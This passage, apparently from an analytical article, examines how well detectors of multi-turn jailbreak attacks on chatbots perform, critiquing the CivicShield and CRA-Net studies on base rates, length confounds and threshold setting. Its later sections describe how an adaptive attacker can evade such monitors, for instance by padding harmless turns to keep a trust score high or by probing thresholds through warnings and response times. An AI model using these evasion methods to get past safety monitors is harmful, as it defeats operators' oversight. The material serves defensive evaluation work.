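Precision is therefore about 0.75%. A reviewer would have to read about 130 harmless conversations for every attack.

In Corll's own test, precision was 81.5%. The detector was no better there, but 588 of the 10,654 test conversations, or 5.5%, were attacks. If $\pi$ is the share of conversations that are attacks, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

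$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Corll takes the 81.5% precision as a sign that the patterns are specific enough for production use, but precision depends on how many attacks the test contained. F1 does too, because it includes precision. It falls from 0.859 in Corll's test to about 0.015 in the example.

The table shows precision at 90.8% recall for different shares of attacks:

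| Share of conversations that are attacks | False positive rate 1.20% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 81.5% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 43% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.75% | 8% | 48% |

The last two columns are optimistic, because raising the threshold to get fewer false alarms normally lowers recall too.

The operator can't learn much from the number of alarms either. In the example, chance alone would give the number of false alarms per million conversations a standard deviation of about 110. That is more than the 91 true alarms, so the total would look much the same if nobody were attacking.

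### A chance of error at every turn

Even with a false alarm chance of only 0.1% per turn, the chance of at least one in a conversation of 40 turns is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{40} \approx 3.9\%,$$

if the turns are independent. In a million such conversations, about 39,000 harmless users would set off an alarm. To keep the rate per conversation at 1%, the operator would need a rate of about 0.025% per turn.

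The turns aren't independent, though, because they come from the same person and usually concern the same subject, and a detector that reads the history processes the same odd message again at every later turn. If a false alarm always repeats at all 40 turns, only 0.1% of harmless conversations are affected, but each gets 40 false alarms. If no conversation gets more than one, 4% are affected. Independence is therefore close to the worst case for the number of people affected, while clustering means that the same people are stopped repeatedly, and a security engineer is more likely to be one of them than someone planning a holiday.

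The chance of a false alarm may also change during a conversation, for example because a running total drifts upwards. An operator should therefore measure the false alarm rate per conversation directly, separately for short and long conversations, instead of calculating it from a rate per turn.

False alarms also add up when several checks examine the same message. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) describes a design for government chatbots with seven layers of checks. Patil estimates that each layer alone refuses at most 3.5% of harmless queries, but that together they would refuse 7.8% if any layer could block a query on its own. The design therefore lets most checks contribute to a decision without making it alone.

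### What to do after an alarm

In the example with 100 attacks, a flagged user has a 0.75% chance of being an attacker. Under the rule from the stopping problem, blocking them makes sense only if missing an attack is more than about 130 times as bad as blocking a harmless conversation. That may be true for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Such a ratio is much harder to defend for a phishing email, so the first alarm should usually lead to a response that disrupts harmless users less than blocking does.

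Adding a second check on the alarms is often the best start. Suppose, for illustration, that it confirms 90% of the true alarms and clears 98% of the false ones. That leaves about 82 attacks and 240 harmless conversations, and precision rises from 0.75% to 25%. Human reviewers spending five minutes on each conversation would need 27 hours, compared with about 1,000 hours for all the original alarms.

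The 98% has to come from conversations that the first detector flagged, because the two checks may be confused by the same things. Patil's estimates of how often attackers get through show how much this matters. With four layers that miss 30%, 15%, 20% and 5% of attacks, an attacker would get past all of them 0.045% of the time if the misses were independent. If the misses are strongly correlated, Patil puts the figure at 8.2%. (The formula printed with this estimate gives about 4%, which is still nearly a hundred times the independent figure.)

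The possible responses differ in what they cost harmless users and in what they fail to prevent:

| Response | Cost to a harmless user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Second automatic check | A short delay | May repeat the first detector's mistake |
| Warning, or a question about the purpose | One more message to read or write | An attacker can lie, and learns that a message drew attention |
| More limited answer | Some missing detail | The remaining detail may be enough for an attacker |
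| Switch to another model | Possibly worse answers | The other model may also supply the missing part |
| Human review | A wait, if the reply is held back | Reviewers can read only a small share of conversations |
| Block | No answer, or the end of the conversation | The attacker can start again |

Mishra and colleagues recommend a similar order. Their system would first warn the user and ask about intent, then require confirmation or a stronger login, then switch to a more cautious model, and end the session only if the risk persists. They would also give users and auditors a short account of which signals rose, leaving out the thresholds so that attackers can't aim just below them. In practice, OpenAI's cybersecurity monitors have sent some requests suspected of misuse to a less capable model.

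The order only helps if the response comes before the harmful reply is sent. A reviewer who reads the conversation an hour later can close the account but can't take back the reply. Patil estimates that each case sent to a person would take 2 to 15 minutes, which is a long wait for someone asking a simple question. Automatic checks therefore have to handle most of the cases where the next reply might enable harm.

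### Flagging and blocking in CivicShield

Patil tested a simulation of four of CivicShield's layers. A filter looks for known attack patterns, and a semantic check compares the meaning of each message with sample sentences from attacks and from ordinary government business. The other two layers are a running risk score and an anomaly detector, which looks for conversations with unusual statistics.

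If only the semantic check detects a problem, CivicShield flags the message. It still answers, but it logs the exchange, compares results from several models and marks the conversation for later human review. It blocks the message if the pattern filter also detects a problem, if the semantic check detects one at two or more turns, or if the risk score passes 0.5. When it blocks a message, it offers an alternative, such as a human agent.

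Patil reports that this rule reduced the false positive rate from 13.8% to 2.9%. The results for the separate test sets look quite different:

| Harmless test set | Number | Detected by any layer | Counted after the graduated response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn conversations | 150 | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Patil's own difficult requests | 20 | 5.0% | 0% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless part | 100 | 17.0% | 0% |
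| XSTest | 450 | 13.3% | 0% |
| All | 720 | 13.8% | 2.9% |

The 2.9% is 21 cases out of 720, and 14% of the 150 conversations is also 21. All the remaining false positives were therefore in multi-turn conversations, where the graduated response didn't help. It worked on single requests partly because they have no second turn for the semantic check to flag. The graduated response also let most harmful single requests through to the later layers, blocking only 16.8% from HarmBench and 2.0% from JailbreakBench. Patil argues that the later layers would handle the flagged requests, but the simulation doesn't include those layers.

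The anomaly detector alone flagged 16 of the 150 harmless conversations. Under the written rule, a flag from that detector isn't enough to block a conversation, and at most six of the 150 met one of the listed conditions for a block. If the simulation had followed the rule, it would have blocked 4% or less of the harmless conversations.

The anomaly detector's own false positive rate, 10.7%, is also a poor guide to its rate on new conversations. It flags a conversation if any of six measurements is more than two standard deviations above the average, and Patil calculated the averages from the same 150 conversations. If the six measurements were independent and followed bell curves, this rule would flag about 13% of ordinary conversations, whatever they contained.

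### Building a fair test

A good test needs attacks and harmless conversations that are as similar as possible except in purpose. The operator should take the harmless ones from real traffic, and use separate conversations for training the detector, setting the threshold and measuring the result. The test should record the turn at which each alarm occurs, and end with an attacker trying to get around the finished system. If a test omits any of these steps, the detector can look much better than it is.

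Mishra and colleagues provide unusually clear examples, partly because they report many of the problems themselves. Their framework, called Conversational Risk Accumulation, uses three signals. One is drift, the distance in meaning between the user's opening purpose and a summary of the current conversation. Another tracks what the model has disclosed about each person or organisation, and gives more weight to sensitive facts and to nearly complete profiles. The last rises when the model's refusals become less frequent, usually over a window of six turns. With each signal scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the combined score at turn $t$ is

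$$\text{CRA}(t) = 0.35\,\tilde S_1(t) + 0.45\,S_2(t) + 0.20\,\tilde S_3(t),$$

where $\tilde S_1$ is drift, $S_2$ disclosure and $\tilde S_3$ the decline in refusals.

They also trained CRA-Net, a recurrent network with about 52,000 parameters, to combine these signals with others such as the length of the reply. During training, they penalised the network if its internal state revealed the length of the conversation. A variant called CRA-Net DA has a further penalty for revealing the family of attack. The aim is to stop the network from relying on clues that work in only one dataset.

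### When length gives the answer away

The weighted score had a ROC-AUC of 0.9999 on a public collection of 1,800 conversations based on *CoSafe* (2024), a benchmark of multi-turn safety tests. But all 750 gradual attacks in the collection had three user messages and all 1,050 other conversations had one, so counting user messages alone gives a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0.

GPT-4o-mini, which read the full transcripts, scored only 0.659, probably because many of the other conversations were direct attacks rather than harmless chats, so a judge looking for danger would find it in both groups. The detectors that scored best were good at separating the dataset's two groups, but an operator needs to separate attacks of either kind from harmless chats.

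Mishra and colleagues then compared the same attacks with 132 ordinary chats of three user messages each from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users. The ROC-AUC of the weighted score fell to 0.083, meaning that a random harmless chat scored as more suspicious than a random attack about 92% of the time. The drift signal responds to any change of subject, and these users changed the subject more than the attackers did.

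CivicShield's best results have a similar weakness. In the simulation, it detected all 40 gradual escalation attacks and all 30 slow-drift attacks, which Patil had scripted. The escalation attacks had 10 to 15 turns and the slow-drift attacks 18 to 25, while the harmless conversations had 3 to 10. Flagging every conversation with more than ten turns would have caught all the attacks except any with exactly ten, with no false alarms. The number of turns is also one of the anomaly detector's six measurements. The running risk score caught all 70 attacks without using the number of turns directly, so length may not fully explain the results. But a running score also has more chances to rise in a long conversation.

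Patil presents the 100% detection rate alongside the false positive rate of 2.9%. For multi-turn conversations, the matching false positive rate is 14%.

The harmless conversations in a test need to match the attacks in more than length. For their benchmark, CRA-Bench, Mishra and colleagues generated 600 attacks and 600 harmless twins on the same subjects, all with eight user messages. In one family of attacks, the user collects facts about a person piece by piece. These attacks were about invented people, while their harmless twins were about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing. The name-recognition software found more names in the harmless twins, and the weighted score's ROC-AUC for this family was only 0.159.

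A quick precaution is to try separating the two groups with features that shouldn't distinguish them, such as the number of turns, the number of names or the average message length. If any of these gives a ROC-AUC far from 0.5 in either direction, a detector could be using it instead of recognising attacks.

### Attacks the detector hasn't met

CRA-Net had a ROC-AUC of 0.993 on the first version of CRA-Bench, whose conversations came from a small set of written templates. Mishra and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini write eight paraphrases of each template and repeated the experiment with the larger set. CRA-Net's ROC-AUC fell to 0.829, and for attacks that split a task into parts it was only 0.417, worse than guessing. CRA-Net DA still had a ROC-AUC of 0.919, so the extra penalty seems to make it less dependent on particular wording.

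A harder test leaves one family of attacks out of training. On the original version, CRA-Net's ROC-AUC was 1.000 for attacks that gradually wear down refusals, 0.447 for split tasks and 0.000 for collecting personal facts. The last figure means that every harmless twin scored higher than every attack. With five families, training on four and testing on the fifth gave an average of 0.628. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the detector isn't ready for unfamiliar kinds of attack. A random split between training and test data would not have revealed this weakness, because both would have contained every family.

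Guard models can also do much worse on a new dataset. On one, Llama Guard 3-1B had a ROC-AUC of only 0.695 and would have had to flag every harmless conversation to catch 90% of the attacks. Those attacks come from *CoSafe*, for which GPT-4 was told to invent the two earlier turns and reword the final question, although Mishra and colleagues describe the attacks as written by people. The low score shows that a nearly perfect result on one dataset may not carry over to another, but it doesn't show how well the guard would handle human attackers.

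Patil's simulation also detected single requests more often when Patil had written them than when they came from an outside benchmark. It detected 76.7% of the requests Patil wrote in the style of HarmBench and 71.2% of those actually in HarmBench. For JailbreakBench, the figures were 70.0% and 47.0%. Patil had no outside collection of multi-turn attacks, so the 100% detection rate for those attacks could not be checked in the same way.

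### Setting the threshold on separate conversations

A detector can rank conversations well and still miss most attacks at its chosen threshold. CRA-Net had a ROC-AUC of 0.919 in separating CoSafe attacks from harmless ShareGPT chats of matched length. But the threshold that caught 90% of the attacks in CRA-Bench's validation data caught only 20.7% of the CoSafe attacks, while flagging 1.8% of the ShareGPT chats.

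Moving from test data to ordinary chats can also cause the opposite problem, as with the gradient detector that flagged nine out of ten real conversations. Mishra and colleagues tried several combinations of detector and threshold on about 1,000 ShareGPT chats, or 120 in the first row:

| Detector | Data used to set the threshold | Threshold | Ordinary chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | CoSafe collection | 0.018 | 100% |
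| Weighted score | CRA-Bench, paraphrased, three families | 0.643 | 0% |
| CRA-Net | CRA-Bench, paraphrased, three families | 0.643 | 20% |
| CRA-Net DA | CRA-Bench, original, three families | 0.667 | 60% |
| CRA-Net DA | CRA-Bench, paraphrased, three families | 0.697 | 0% |
| CRA-Net | CRA-Bench, paraphrased, five families | 0.509 | 80% |
| CRA-Net DA | CRA-Bench, paraphrased, five families | 0.476 | 100% |

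On the paraphrased benchmark with three families, the rates range from 0% to 20%, depending on the detector. The full range is 0% to 100%. For CRA-Net DA on the original benchmark, the paper's discussion gives 0% instead of 60%, but 60% is presumably correct because a note under the results explains it.

The weighted score's 0% is doubtful too. Its threshold of 0.643 is the same as CRA-Net's, although the two detectors score on different scales. The researchers seem to have applied CRA-Net's threshold to both. At such a high threshold, the weighted score would probably miss most attacks as well.

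Mishra and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on ordinary chats instead, so that the detector flags no more than, say, 1% of them, then measuring how many attacks it catches. This is sensible because ordinary chats are plentiful and determine the false alarm rate. They report that CRA-Net DA, with a threshold of 0.492, flagged none of the 1,000 chats and caught every attack in CRA-Bench's test data.

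That result is hard to believe. At the lower threshold of 0.476, the same detector supposedly caught only 90% of the attacks, and raising a threshold can't make a detector catch more. The 90% may be the target from the validation data rather than a measured result. If so, a tenth of the attacks in one random sample scored below 0.476, while none of the roughly 200 in another scored below 0.492, which is extremely unlikely. The figures also imply that all 1,000 chats had scores within a range of 0.016. With scores so close together, a small change in the traffic or the model could take the detector from no false alarms to a false alarm for everyone.

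The researchers also chose the threshold and reported the false positive rate on the same chats. Even with 1,000 new chats and no false alarms, the true rate could be higher than zero. If the rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarm in $n$ harmless conversations is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$f \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a defence raises no false alarms in 1,000 harmless conversations, an operator can be 95% confident that its false alarm rate is below about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a million harmless conversations would still produce 3,000 false alarms. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, the operator would need about 30,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

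Only real traffic can easily supply that many conversations, and an operator can run the detector on it without acting on the alarms. People still have to read the flagged conversations, because some may be real attacks. The measured false-alarm rate also depends on how the conversations were selected. Mishra and colleagues removed ShareGPT chats that contained certain unsafe keywords, and Corll kept only conversations in which every turn had been marked as non-toxic. Filters like these remove attacks, but they also remove some of the harmless conversations most likely to cause false alarms, including those of security workers. An operator should report the false-alarm rate for such users separately.

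### Measuring delay and letting the attacker adapt

A test for live conversations also has to measure when the alarm goes off. On the original CRA-Bench, CRA-Net raised it on average 1.83 turns before the end of the eight-turn attacks, and CRA-Net DA raised it 3.65 turns before. But CRA-Net DA also flagged 29.2% of the harmless twins, while CRA-Net flagged 0.8%. Any comparison of delays should therefore use thresholds that give the detectors the same false positive rate.

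A measure of how early an alarm sounds would be more useful if it counted the turns from the alarm to the harm-enabling turn, rather than to the end of the conversation, and were reported with the share of attacks that set off no alarm in time. Mishra and colleagues define their measure as the number of turns before the attack pattern begins, but they report turns before the end of the session. Their refusal signal can't give an early warning in any case, because it needs at least one full window of turns after refusals start to decline. With the usual window of six turns, many attacks would already be over.

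Patil's simulation detected the escalation attacks at turn 4.8 on average, before the openly hostile requests at turns 9 to 12. If real attackers followed the same scripts, that would leave plenty of time to act.

Mishra and colleagues describe three ways to alter their test attacks: inserting harmless turns, paraphrasing and changing how names appear. Their results tables don't include these tests. Such fixed changes are worth testing, but a defence also needs to be tested against an attacker who can react to it. Patil cites a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against 12 defences. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero.

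CivicShield's trust score shows what such an attacker could look for. In the simulation, trust ranges from 0 to 4. It falls by 2 when the system detects manipulation and rises by 0.5 after a harmless turn. If the system detects manipulation in a share $q$ of the turns, and treats the rest as harmless, the average change per turn, away from the two limits, is

$$0.5(1-q) - 2q = 0.5 - 2.5q.$$

Trust therefore tends to rise whenever $q$ is below 20%. This protects harmless users from occasional mistakes, but an attacker who adds more than four harmless turns for each detected one can also keep trust high. Patil's proof that an attacker's trust falls towards zero assumes that the system detects more than a fifth of the attacker's turns. Patil acknowledges that a fully adaptive attacker may get around the limits derived from this model.

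The attacker in the test should therefore face the complete system, including its warnings, limited answers and changes of model, because each can reveal something about the threshold. Patil notes that response time can also reveal it if suspicious messages take longer to process. The attacker should also be able to probe the system in several conversations before making the real attempt in a new one, which Patil considers the hardest case for CivicShield.

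The test result should include the number of attempts allowed, because the adaptive attacker in the TurnGate tests succeeded far more often when it had more attempts.
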